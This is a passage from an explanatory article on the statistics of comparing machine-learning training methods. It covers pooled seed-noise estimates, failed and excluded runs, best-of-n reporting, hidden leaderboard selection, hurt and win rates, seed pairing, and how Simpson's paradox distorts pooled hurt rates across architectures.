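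A study with only two seeds per cell can estimate the noise by combining many cells. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five published changes to a language model of about 51 million parameters. They included a different optimiser and mixture-of-experts layers, which send each word piece to a few specialised subnetworks. Turning each change on or off gives 32 combinations. Sengupta trained a balanced half of them, 16 cells, with two seeds each, for 32 core runs, and added three more runs to one cell.

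Two runs that differ by d have a sample variance of d²/2. On its own this is nearly worthless, since it has one degree of freedom. Sengupta averages over all 16 cells:

σ̂² = (4s_H² + ½ Σ d_c²) / 19.

Here s_H² is the variance of the cell with five runs, which has weight 4 because five runs give four degrees of freedom. For each of the other 15 cells, d_c is the difference between the cell's two runs. Each of these cells adds one degree of freedom, for a total of 19. The result was σ̂ = 0.0036 nats, where nats are the unit of the model's prediction loss. With 19 degrees of freedom instead of one, the t multiplier for a single comparison drops from 12.7 to 2.1.

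The design also saves runs by using every core run in every comparison. The effect of a change is the average loss of the 16 runs that include it minus the average of the 16 that do not, with a standard error of 0.0036 × √(1/16 + 1/16) = 0.0013. After correction for 15 comparisons, the margin is ±0.0043. Four changes lowered the loss by 0.019 to 0.098, and the fifth had an effect of +0.0018, which is within the margin. Testing the changes one at a time, with 16 runs for each change and 16 for a common baseline, would have taken 96 runs. However, the design cannot separate each effect from one particular interaction among the other four changes.

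Before repeating the runs, Sengupta had estimated σ from the scatter of the 15 effects, assuming that most of them were close to zero. That gave about 0.020, almost six times too high, because many of the effects were real. With that estimate, only three of the five changes stood out from the noise.

The pooled formula assumes that all cells have the same σ and that their errors are independent. Sengupta notes that neither is certain, since all cells with the same seed saw identical data. Equal spread is plausible for 16 variants of one small model, but it would be a poor assumption for Coakley and Gundersen's CIFAR-10 cells, where ResNet56 varied about three times as much as ResNet20 and ResNet110. Pooling those three gives a standard deviation of 0.39 points, which is more than twice ResNet110's own and about two thirds of ResNet56's. In a study of several architecture families, the team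 should pool only within groups whose spreads look similar.

### Varying more than the seed

A score also depends on which examples are in the training and test sets and on how the researchers tuned the hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training, such as the learning rate. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured each source of variance separately on five tasks with images, text and molecules. They varied each source in training 200 times and repeated the tuning 20 times for each search method. Redrawing the data caused the most variance. New initial weights generally caused less than half as much. Rerunning the tuning caused about as much variance as new weights.

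Holding a source fixed makes the scores look steadier, but every run then shares the same accident, such as an easy test set. If σ² is the variance of the scores and ρ their average correlation, the average of k runs has variance

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ².

Adding runs shrinks the first term but barely changes the second. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred runs give about as much information as nine independent runs, and no number of runs can give more than ten independent runs would.

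The ideal procedure redraws everything and repeats the tuning for each run. This took 1,070 hours for 100 runs, compared with 21 hours when the settings were tuned once and reused. Bouthillier and colleagues found that tuning once and varying only the initial weights, the usual practice, was equivalent to at most two ideal runs, however many runs they made. Redrawing the data was equivalent to between two and ten ideal runs, depending on the task. Varying everything except the tuning required no additional computing time, and was equivalent to as many as 100 ideal runs on the most favourable task but no more than two on the least favourable.

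This is consistent with Jordan's finding that varying one source of randomness in training gives nearly the full spread. Jordan kept the training and test sets fixed, so changing the seed could not measure the uncertainty from the choice of data.

Repeated data splits reduce that uncertainty when a dataset is small. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, repeatedly divided a dataset at random into training and test parts, retrained each time and averaged the scores. Averaging over twenty splits reduced test noise as much as using a single test set about four to eleven times larger would, depending on the model and data. In every setting they tried, the benefit was still growing at five splits, which is where a common rule stops when each split holds out a fifth of the data.

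Averaging over runs retrained on a fixed split reduces only the part of the test noise that depends on which test items a particular run gets wrong. The rest depends on which items are in the test set, and every run shares it.

The benefit of K splits is roughly K/(1 + (K − 1)ω), where ω measures how much models from different splits make the same errors on the same items. With 20 splits, the benefit is a factor of about 10 if ω = 0.05 and about 4 if ω = 0.2. A team can estimate ω after three splits and stop early if it is high. Eve and colleagues found that using more splits helped to put two methods in the right order, but that a significance test within one set of splits still missed most of the real differences. If a benchmark has an official fixed test set, scores from other splits are not comparable with published scores.

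### Failed runs and missing runs

In one comparison, Eve and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict star ratings from reviews. XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in roughly 70–85% of single-split comparisons, but its average score was slightly lower than BERT's because some of its runs failed to learn. If the researchers had excluded those runs as accidents, XLM-RoBERTa would have looked better by both measures.

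Researchers running a large study therefore need to account for every run they planned. Some runs never start, some crash because of a hardware or software fault, and some diverge, meaning the training loss grows out of control. Others finish, but the researchers later exclude them. These outcomes affect a hurt rate differently.

Suppose the invented team tries a much stronger regulariser on 50 pairs of runs. All 50 baseline runs finish, but ten of the regularised ones do not:

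| Outcome of the regularised run | Pairs | Hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 40 | 10 |
| Diverged | 8 | 8 |
| Stopped by a power cut | 2 | unknown |
| All planned pairs | 50 | 18 to 20 |

Counting only finished runs gives a hurt rate of 10/40 = 25%. But a user whose training diverges has fared worse than with the baseline, so the eight diverged runs count as hurts, which raises the rate to 18/48 = 37.5%. The power cut was unrelated to the regulariser, so the team can leave out those two pairs or, better, rerun them with the same seeds. If it can do neither, it can report a range for all 50 pairs, from 36% if both missing comparisons are wins to 40% if both are hurts.

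Dropping diverged runs can also bias a comparison against the new method. If the baseline diverges and the new method trains normally, the pair is a win for the new method, and dropping it hides a real advantage. Such pairs are easier to count as wins or losses than to average, because a diverged run often has no usable score but is still plainly worse than a finished one.

If a run crashes because only the new method needs more memory than the GPU has, the crash is an effect of the method rather than a technical fault. The safest course is to define crashes, divergences and valid exclusions in writing before looking at any scores.

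Sengupta gives an example of a legitimate exclusion. A bug in the GPU code gave the model access to the next word it was supposed to predict, so its losses were excellent but meaningless. Sengupta fixed the bug, excluded the affected runs and disclosed this in the paper. Sengupta also tells readers to count the 32 core runs separately from the tuning runs and the extra repeats.

The planned number of runs matters even when every run finishes. A team that tests after ten seeds and, if the result is not significant, adds ten more and tests again has two chances of a false positive. This raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 8%, and each further test raises it more. Readers can only detect this if the paper states how many runs the team planned.

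### Reporting the best seed

Some papers train a model several times and report only the highest score. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) calculates how much this inflates results. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a method no better than the baseline would appear to gain 5.8 points on average if its best of five runs were compared with the baseline's mean. Comparing the best run of each method is still unfair if one has more runs, since the best of ten would have an average advantage of 1.9 points over the best of five. Papers often don't report the number of runs.

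Choosing a seed on validation data and then reporting its test score is a different practice. Practitioners do the same when they train several models and deploy the best, so the score describes something a user can obtain. The expected test score after choosing among n runs is

μ + ρ × σ × b_n,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the test scores, ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores across runs, and b_n is the bell-curve factor, such as 1.16 for five runs. With σ = 5 and ρ = 0.5, choosing among five runs gains 2.9 points. With ρ = 0 it gains nothing. Bajgar and colleagues found correlations close to zero in some of their experiments, much as Jordan's best networks on one half of the test set were merely average on the other.

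The comparison is fair if the baseline gets the same number of tries, and the paper must state that number. The selected score is still a single draw, so Bajgar and colleagues propose training more than n models and estimating the expected score of the best of n. They rank the m runs by validation score from worst to best and give the run in position i the weight (i/m)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/m)ⁿ. For the five baseline scores of ResNet-18 and n = 2, the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25. If the validation and test rankings agree, the estimate is 76.5, compared with a mean of 76.3 and a best run of 76.9.

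### Hidden selection on leaderboards

The same bias can arise when a company tests many versions of a model privately and submits the best one to a public leaderboard. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) starts from a documented case in which Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before a release. If 27 equally good variants had independent scores, the best score would be about two standard errors above their shared expected score by luck alone.

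However, variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores are correlated and picking the best one benefits less from luck. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related variants required the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders do not know how many variants there were or how correlated they are, so Yang and Chen calculate, for each assumed correlation, the largest number of hidden variants at which a published lead would still be convincing. One lead in their illustration remains convincing with up to 17 variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56.

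The correlation has to be calculated for the score that the leaderboard uses. In one family of fine-tuned models, it was 0.90 when all test questions were pooled but 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. The smaller benchmark had 9% of the questions but contributed 91% of the sampling variance of that average, which caused the difference.

The audit then examined 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that a model is better than the one ranked just below it, and 391 lacked statistical support even before any allowance for selection. Uncertainty from the choice of test questions therefore undermines far more rankings on this leaderboard than hidden selection does. Selection can still remove the support for the few clear leads, and the third-ranked model's lead lost its support with as few as three hidden variants. The audit considers only variation from test questions, so a claim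 about the training method behind a model would also have to allow for variation between seeds.

### When only one run per cell is affordable

A team can't do 16 or 99 runs per method when one run takes weeks on thousands of GPUs. Even with smaller models, it may learn more by using its compute for another dataset or a larger model than for a tenth seed. A strict minimum number of seeds would also exclude groups with little compute, including some whose effects are large enough to detect with fewer seeds.

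Single runs are weak evidence about small effects. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated comparisons based on five tasks and declared a winner when one run beat another by a margin typical of published improvements. This rule had a false-positive rate of about 10% and missed about 75% of improvements large enough for the better method to win at least three quarters of paired runs.

A single pair of runs can support a claim about a method if the gain is large compared with a σ known from similar cells. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2σ, so it must exceed 2.8σ to be significant at the 5% level. That threshold is 0.55 points for an image classifier with σ = 0.2 and 14 points for Verma's models, which have σ = 5. For 80% power, the true gain must be about 4σ. The team has to take σ from earlier work or from a few repeated cells, because a single run gives no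 estimate of it.

Having only one run per cell matters less when there are many cells. If a team trains 60 varied architectures once with a method and once without, the 60 differences already include the seed noise. Their spread gives a standard error for the average effect, provided the architectures are different enough to count as independent. The team still cannot tell which architectures the method harms, because any single hurt may be noise. A second seed in some cells would allow a pooled noise estimate like Sengupta's. The best way to divide a budget between seeds and architectures depends on how much the effect varies from one architecture to another.

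Verma also accepts single runs for quantities that one run measures many times, such as the speed of a model over repeated batches. In one case, Verma used one seed to measure how well a small model predicts a larger one's output, and put the uncertainty at ±2 points because the result varied little between prompts and sampling settings. That reasoning holds for a fixed model, where the seed affects only sampling, but not for a training method, because agreement between prompts does not show what another training run would produce. Verma had claimed from one seed that four-bit training matched the quality of 16-bit training, and withdrew the claim after checking it against the sample-size formula.

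A study with one run per cell can report what its trained models did, such as "This model scored 71.2 and the baseline 69.8 on these 500 questions." It needs at least a second seed to claim that "the method adds 1.4 points."

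## What does a hurt rate measure?

Even with hundreds of comparisons, a hurt rate includes accidental hurts along with real ones, so it depends on the spread between seeds as well as on the method's effect.

A simple model shows how the two combine. Suppose that the scores of single runs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ for both the baseline and the new method, that the new method raises the mean by δ, and that the noise in the two runs is independent. The difference between one new run and one baseline run then has mean δ and variance σ² + σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. The new run is worse whenever this difference falls below zero, which gives

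hurt rate = Φ(−δ/(σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the method adds one point and σ is also one point, the hurt rate is Φ(−0.71), or 24%. If σ is four points, the same gain gives Φ(−0.18), or 43%. A method with no effect has a hurt rate of 50% whatever σ is, because two draws from one distribution are equally likely to land in either order.

In this model, the method raises the average score of every network even though the hurt rate is 43%. Because the rate depends only on the ratio δ/σ, it can also differ between architectures when the method improves them equally. On CIFAR-10, Coakley and Gundersen measured a σ of 0.61 points for ResNet56 and 0.17 for ResNet110. A method that added 0.3 points to both would hurt 36% of the ResNet56 comparisons and 11% of the ResNet110 comparisons. A reader might wrongly conclude that the method suits ResNet110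 better.

### Single runs and cell averages

The team can also average the seeds in each cell first, and count a hurt when the new method's average is below the baseline's. Averaging n seeds divides the noise by √n, so the rate becomes Φ(−δ√n/(σ√2)):

| True change in the mean | σ | Hurt rate, single runs | Hurt rate, averages of 5 seeds | Hurt rate, averages of 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 24% | 6% | 0.1% |
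| +1 | 4 | 43% | 35% | 21% |
| 0 | any | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 1 | 76% | 94% | 99.9% |

The single-run rate matters to someone who will train a network only once. The cell-level rate is how often a study of n seeds would find a lower average, and it changes with n even if the method stays the same. A 6% rate from one paper and a 24% rate from another may describe the same effect. A report therefore has to state which rate it gives and, for a cell-level rate, how many seeds each cell had.

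In a real study, the method's effect differs between architectures. Suppose the true gains across architectures have a mean of one point and a standard deviation of one point, so the method lowers the true average score of 16% of them. With σ = 1, the single-run hurt rate is 28%, the five-seed rate is 20% and the twenty-seed rate is 17%. As the team adds seeds, the cell-level rate approaches the share of architectures that the method truly harms, while the single-run rate stays at 28%.

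### Ties, margins and the size of a loss

If the runs are not matched by seed, the team can compare every new run with every baseline run. For ResNet-18 in the invented study, this gives 25 comparisons instead of five, with 17 wins, six hurts and two ties. The win rate is 68% if a tie counts as zero wins, 72% if it counts as half a win and 76% if it counts as a full win. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), a study of 61 Atari games, uses both of the last two conventions. Counting ties as wins suits its question of whether a new algorithm at least matches the standard one. However, when ties occur, an algorithm identical to the baseline then gets a win rate above 50%.

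Counting differences smaller than a margin t as ties removes some of the hurts that occur by chance. The hurt rate becomes Φ(−(δ + t)/(σ√2)). With σ = 1 and a margin of half a point, a method with no effect still has 36% hurts and 36% wins. Reducing its hurts to 5% requires a margin of 2.33σ, but a method that truly lowers scores by one point would then have a hurt rate of only 17%. The team should therefore base the margin on the smallest loss that matters to users and choose it before seeing the scores.

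*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin of five points. The study tested "skills", written instructions added to an AI agent, across four models and many tasks. One type of skill improved the score in 14 of 96 comparisons, lowered it in 21 and left it within five points in 61. Its hurt rate is 22% of all comparisons, or 60% of the 35 in which the score moved beyond the margin, so a paper needs to state the denominator as well as the margin.

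A count also ignores the size of each change. If a method adds 0.1 points in 19 runs and loses 40 points in the twentieth, its hurt rate is only 5%, but it lowers the score by 1.9 points on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends reporting the "probability of improvement", the chance that one algorithm beats another on a random task, but warns that it ignores the size of the improvement. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024), the new algorithm had only about a 50% probability of improvement over its closest rival, although its mean score was much higher.

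The interquartile mean, which the 2021 paper also recommends, can hide collapses too, because it drops the best and worst quarters of the runs. In *SUN* (2026), a study of programs that learn to explore mazes, one variant collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. It ranked second by interquartile mean but fifth by median. A hurt rate would at least have counted each collapse that fell below the baseline. Reporting the typical and worst loss beside the rate supplies most of the information that the rate leaves out. In the invented study, the four ViT-S hurts average 0.6 points, while the two ResNet hurts are 0.1 points each.

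Pass/fail outcomes avoid this problem because every loss has the same size. *TransHarness* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds a language model, reports the share of attempts that changed from failure to success and the share that changed from success to failure. The first share minus the second equals the change in the overall score. But the second share can't exceed the baseline's success rate. If the baseline solves 10% of tasks and the new version fails half of those, the second share is only 5%. *TransHarness* therefore also defines the loss as a share of what the baseline solved.

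### What pairing by seed changes

The formula so far assumes independent noise. If the two runs share a seed and their scores have correlation ρ across seeds, the variance of the difference falls from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the hurt rate becomes

Φ(−δ/(σ√(2(1 − ρ)))).

Sharing a seed between two runs removes noise from their comparison only if their results are positively correlated. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, simulated an economy of 100 households in which a learning algorithm sets the taxes. Over 22 seeds, outcomes with and without a universal basic income had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. In one setting, the basic income reduced wealth inequality by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% interval was 0.027 to 0.052 with pairing, but it included zero when Sharma analysed the same runs as if they were independent. The correlations are probably high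 because the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the algorithm settles into, and the basic income rarely changes that.

Neural networks may behave quite differently because their training is so unstable. The invented ResNet-18 scores have a correlation of 0.67, but with five pairs the 95% interval is about −0.5 to 0.98. Bouthillier and colleagues are nearly right that pairing does no harm, and they advise it even when in doubt. But a negative correlation would make the paired comparison noisier than an unpaired one, and with five seeds and no correlation, the paired interval is about 20% wider because it has four degrees of freedom instead of eight. Pairing should help most with the data split, which was the largest source of variance in their experiments.

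Pairing leaves the average difference unchanged but changes the hurt rate itself. With δ = σ, the rate is 24% at ρ = 0, 16% at ρ = 0.5 and 1% at ρ = 0.9. More runs will not make these rates converge, because each measures a different quantity.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proves the same point for language models, which choose each token partly at random. Suppose one model gives the better of two possible answers 40% of the time and another does so 50% of the time. With separate random numbers, the weaker model wins 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of comparisons and the stronger one wins 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. With shared random numbers, under a common way of sampling, the weaker model never wins and the stronger one wins 10%. The gap is ten percentage points in both cases. In the paper's experiments, sharing random numbers cut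 the number of samples needed by up to 75% for similar models and made almost no difference for very dissimilar ones.

A paired study can test its result by flipping the signs of its differences. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models with random rewards, takes one difference per shared training seed, assigns plus and minus signs to these differences in every possible way, and checks how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Five seeds allow 32 assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. The test therefore needs at least six seeds to reach the 5% level, even if every seed favours the new method.

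### How many runs did the method really harm?

An average effect doesn't show how many cases were harmed. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (Wu, Jiang and Luo, 2025) compares two groups of patients. In one, a drug helps 80% and harms 20%; in the other, it helps 60% and does nothing for the rest. The average effect is 0.6 in both. Jin and colleagues found a real case among their agents, where a skill raised scores by 6.60 points on 53 mathematics problems and lowered them by 4.93 points on another 71, for an average effect of almost exactly zero.

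In medicine nobody can observe the harmed share directly, because each patient either receives the treatment or does not. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) calls this share the fraction negatively affected and shows that even unlimited data from a randomised experiment usually cannot determine it. For example, if half of a website's users click a button under the old design and half click it under the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped half of all users from clicking and persuaded the other half to start.

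The data still limit what the harmed share can be. If a share p₀ of seeds succeeds under the baseline and p₁ under the new method, the harmed share is at least p₀ − p₁ (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. Kallus also gives bounds for continuous scores. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and a mean gain of δ, the bounds are zero and 2Φ(−δ/(2σ)). With δ = σ, the new method may have lowered the score on anywhere from 0% to 62% of seeds. The upper figure requires an odd pattern, in which the new score is just below the baseline for most seeds and far above it for the rest.

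Readers therefore cannot calculate how many seeds did worse from a paper that prints only "76.3 ± 0.4" and "76.6 ± 0.4". The 24% from the first formula is one value within the bounds, calculated by assuming independence. If the scores jointly follow a bell curve and their correlation is not negative, 24% is the upper limit. Wu and colleagues show that assuming a positive correlation can tighten the upper bound considerably, though that assumption needs outside support.

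Splitting the data by known characteristics also narrows the bounds. Suppose a team asks only whether training succeeds, and the success rate is 50% both with and without the method. The harmed share then lies between 0% and 50%, so the pooled figures alone can't show that the method harmed any runs. Suppose also that half of the runs are ResNets, whose success rate falls from 90% to 70% with the method, and half are vision transformers, whose rate rises from 10% to 30%. The harmed share is then 20% to 30% for the ResNets and 0% to 10% for the transformers, or 10% to 20% overall.

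Unlike doctors, who can't both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated, machine learning researchers can train the same network from the same seed with and without the method. These paired runs show which seeds scored lower with the method, but another GPU or software version can reverse the order of two close scores. Knowing that seed 3 did worse is also of little use to someone who will train with seed 4,071. It is more useful to know whether the method lowers an architecture's average score, which the team can estimate with enough seeds.

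### Comparing the baseline with itself

A study can measure how many hurts chance produces by running the baseline twice and comparing the results. *What Does a Harness Buy?* calls the second, unchanged run a rerun, and a task whose outcome differs between two runs a flip. If a model solves a task with probability p, two attempts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and half of those flips count as hurts. For tasks the model solves half the time, 25% of comparisons between the baseline and its rerun show a hurt.

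*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to language models that train on their own answers. It counts the problems a model learns to solve and those it "corrupts", meaning those it solved before training but not after. It also evaluates an untrained copy of the model in the same way. With one answer per problem on 200 mathematics problems, the untrained copy appeared to learn six and corrupt nine, or 1.5 corrupted for each one learned. Most of this noise came from processing many requests at once. In a direct test, 16 of 200 verdicts changed between two evaluations when 64 requests ran at once, and four changed when requests ran one at a time.

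Their remedy is to sample 128 answers per problem and record a change only when the success rate clearly crosses one half. With this rule, the untrained model showed one corruption and no learning on the same problems. Comparison with an untrained model also helps to establish real harm. On 1,163 problems of middling difficulty, one self-training method corrupted 106, while an untrained model evaluated the same number of times typically showed eight corruptions. The method's average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the same run.

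An untrained copy shows only evaluation noise, and changing the training seed can still reverse a result. One of the methods trains the model on answers that match the majority of its own attempts. Its ratio of corrupted to newly learned problems was 0.55 with one training seed and 1.53 and 1.33 with two others, so the model learned more problems than it corrupted only with the first seed. Xu and colleagues recommend at least three training seeds. Three were enough to expose the instability here but are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

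The null is itself an estimate. Another statistic in the study is the share of problems the untrained model failed in all 128 attempts that the trained model solves at least twice in 128. When the untrained model was compared with itself, this share was zero in a single comparison but 5.8% across 110 comparisons. Four baseline evaluations were too few to estimate the share reliably, while nine gave a value close to that from all eleven. The study needed no extra runs for these evaluations, because the researchers had already tested the untrained model at the start of every experiment.

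For a study of training methods, the equivalent check compares baseline runs that have different seeds. The five ResNet-18 baselines form ten pairs, and in four of them the scores differ by more than 0.5 points. Counting each pair in both orders gives a null hurt rate of 20% at that margin. Without a margin, the null rate is half the share of comparisons that are not ties, so it doesn't need to be measured. Rerunning the baseline with the same seed would not work, because in deterministic mode every comparison would be a tie. If pairing strongly reduces the noise in the main comparison, a null rate from unpaired baseline runs will be too high.

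### Win rates as a rule for decisions

Bouthillier and colleagues use the win rate to decide whether one method is better than another. They estimate the probability that it beats the other in a pair of runs and calculate a 95% interval by resampling the pairs. They conclude that the method is better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the upper end is above 0.75, so the improvement could be large enough to matter. They recommend 29 runs of each method to limit false positives and false negatives to 5% each. Other studies have adopted the 0.75 threshold, including *CoDreamer* (2024), a study of cooperating agents.

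In simulations, this rule falsely declared a winner about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of the improvements that exceeded the threshold. A rule based on averages over 50 runs missed about 90%, but it required a gain of about 2σ, a margin matched to published improvements, while a win probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gain of 0.95σ. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the lower threshold, and Bouthillier and colleagues identify the threshold as the main problem with comparing averages. Their rule is also more lenient than "0.75" suggests, since a method that wins 20 of 29 pairs, or 69%, has an interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.86 and passes. The threshold also scales with σ, regardless of what gain a user would care about, so it corresponds to a gain of 0.2 points for a steady image classifier and almost 5 points for the language models that Verma trained.

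Shelat, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, defend win rates for a different reason. They tested 31 standard techniques for assessing suicide risk on 1,635 posts by only 153 authors, and compared systems on many random subsets of those authors. The subsets overlap, so drawing more of them keeps narrowing the interval around the average difference without adding any new authors. One change whose interval excluded zero then lost 0.0261 on the competition's leaderboard. Shelat and colleagues now accept a change if it wins on at least 80% of the subsets, or 90% if they picked it from many candidates.

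This is a good argument against treating overlapping subsets as independent, but a weaker one against intervals. An interval that treated each author as one observation would not shrink as more subsets were added. The win rate has the advantage of not becoming falsely precise either, but it has no known error rate. If a change happens to do better on these 153 authors, it will win on most subsets drawn from them. Shelat and colleagues state that their 80% and 90% thresholds are conventions, and they publish each win rate so that readers can apply their own.

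An older objection comes from meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. Reviewers used to tally the studies with significant results for and against a treatment, a method called "vote counting". In 1980 the statisticians Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin showed that this method can become less reliable as the number of studies grows. Suppose a treatment works, each study has a 20% chance of detecting the effect, and the reviewer concludes that the treatment works only if more than a third of the studies find a significant benefit. The reviewer reaches the right conclusion 12% of the time with ten studies and about 1% of the time with fifty.

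A machine learning study repeats this mistake if it counts only cells with a significant difference. With five seeds per method and a true gain of one σ everywhere, a t-test detects the gain in about 29% of cells, and the other 71% look as if the method did nothing. Counting every win and hurt, significant or not, avoids this problem because the hurt rate settles near 24% as comparisons accumulate. But for small effects and bell-shaped differences, a test based on signs needs about 57% more comparisons than a t-test on the differences themselves. The sign test can be better when a few runs collapse, because one extreme loss can dominate an average. For most other comparisons, the average difference and its interval are a better basis for deciding whether a method works, and the hurt rate is a useful addition that shows how often a user should expect a worse run.

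## Why can a pooled hurt rate mislead when some architectures have more runs?

Users can read a study's hurt rate as their own risk of a worse run only if they train roughly the same mix of architectures as the study did. Researchers seldom choose that mix with users in mind. Small networks take less compute to train, so they get more seeds. Teams often develop a method on one architecture and add a few others at the end, and they run more follow-up experiments where early results looked interesting. In the invented study, ResNet-18 had 30 of the 50 runs because of the extra sweep over regulariser strengths.

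### The pooled rate as a weighted average

Suppose a larger study compares a new method with its baseline 1,000 times across three architectures: a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters; a transformer; and a state-space model, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a compact running summary.

| Architecture | Comparisons | Share of all comparisons | Hurts | Hurt rate |
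|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 800 | 80% | 80 | 10% |
| Transformer | 150 | 15% | 75 | 50% |
| State-space model | 50 | 5% | 40 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 100% | 195 | 19.5% |

Let n_a be the number of comparisons on architecture a, h_a its hurt rate, and N the total number of comparisons. The pooled rate is the sum of each architecture's rate times its share:

pooled rate = Σ (n_a/N) × h_a = 0.80 × 10% + 0.15 × 50% + 0.05 × 80% = 19.5%.

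The equal-weight rate gives each of the A architectures the same share, 1/A:

equal-weight rate = (10% + 50% + 80%)/3 = 46.7%.

Both rates are correct. The pooled rate is the chance of a hurt if someone picks one of the study's 1,000 comparisons at random. The equal-weight rate is the chance if they first pick an architecture at random and then one of its comparisons. Someone about to train a transformer needs the transformer's own rate, 50%, rather than either of these. A paper could truthfully report that "the method hurt in fewer than one in five comparisons", and most readers would not guess that it hurt at least half the time on two of the three architectures.

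More data can make the problem worse. If the team adds another 1,000 comparisons on the convolutional network, and 10% of them are again hurts, the pooled rate falls to 295/2,000, or 14.8%. The method is no safer than before, and the equal-weight rate is still 46.7%.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) analyse the same arithmetic in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*. Some scores for language systems are a ratio of two sums over a whole dataset, while training optimises the average of the ratios for single examples. The two are equal if every example has the same denominator or the same ratio. Likewise, the pooled hurt rate equals the equally weighted average across architectures if every architecture has the same number of comparisons or the same hurt rate.

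They can also agree by luck, because the gap between them is

pooled rate − equal-weight rate = Σ (n_a/N − 1/A) × (h_a − h̄),

where h̄ is the equal-weight rate. The gap is zero whenever the shares and the rates are uncorrelated. In the example it is −27.2 points. The convolutional network contributes −17.1 points because it has many comparisons and few hurts, and the state-space model contributes −9.4 because it has few comparisons and many hurts. The gap is therefore largest when a team runs most of its experiments where its method works best, which is a natural thing for a team to do.

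### When the better method looks worse

Pooling can do more damage when a study compares the hurt rates of two methods. Suppose researchers tested method A mostly on convolutional networks and method B mostly on transformers:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 90 of 900 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Transformer | 60 of 100 (60%) | 450 of 900 (50%) |
| Pooled rate | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 455 of 1,000 (45.5%) |
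| Equal-weight rate | 35% | 27.5% |

Method B hurts less often on both architectures, but its pooled rate is three times as high. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson's 1951 paper, although Karl Pearson and colleagues had described it in 1899, according to *De-paradox Tree* (2026).

The best-known real case of a misleading pooled rate is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Buyl and De Bie (2022) recount in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* that the university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, even though women had the higher acceptance rate in all but two of the departments they show. The overall rates looked like discrimination against women because women had applied more often to departments with low acceptance rates.

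Method A's pooled hurt rate is 15% and method B's is 45.5%, a difference of −30.5 points that combines two effects. At the average of the two methods' mixes, which is half convolutional networks and half transformers, A's hurt rate is 7.5 points higher than B's. However, the share of comparisons run on convolutional networks is 80 percentage points larger for A than for B. Averaged over both methods, the hurt rate is 7.5% on convolutional networks and 55% on transformers, a difference of 47.5 points, so A's mix lowers its pooled rate by 0.8 × 47.5 = 38 points relative to B's. Together, the two effects give 7.5 − 38 = −30.5 points.

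A single pooled rate needs only unequal counts to be distorted, provided the architectures' rates differ. A reversal also requires the two methods to have different mixes. If both have the same share w_a of their comparisons on each architecture, the difference between their pooled rates is

Σ w_a × (h_a for method A − h_a for method B).

When method B has the lower rate on every architecture, every term is positive, so the sum is too. Pooling therefore cannot reverse the order of two methods if one is better on every architecture and the team tests both on the same architectures with the same number of seeds, though the pooled rate can still be misleading. The order can reverse when readers compare rates from different papers, when one method needs too much memory for the larger networks, or when a team drops diverged runs and so removes more comparisons from one architecture than from another.

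*Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) distinguishes the full reversal from milder effects. One is the amalgamation paradox, in which the pooled association is stronger, or weaker, than in every subgroup. For example, if methods A and B swapped their mixes of architectures, A's pooled hurt rate would be 55% and B's 9.5%. B would rightly look better, but its advantage would appear to be 45.5 points when it is really 5 points on one architecture and 10 on the other.

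Some authors use "Simpson's paradox" more loosely, to include cases where pooling hides an effect without reversing it. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), researchers trained language models to be less biased about one personal attribute and checked whether bias about other attributes got worse. The results showed no such side effect when pooled over all contexts, but splitting them by context showed significant harm for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability in questions with ambiguous contexts. A developer who saw only the pooled result would have missed this harm, just as they would in a true reversal.

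### Standardising to a common mix

The remedy for different mixes is to choose one mix and apply it to both methods, which statisticians call standardisation. If the chosen mix is 70% convolutional networks and 30% transformers, the standardised rates are

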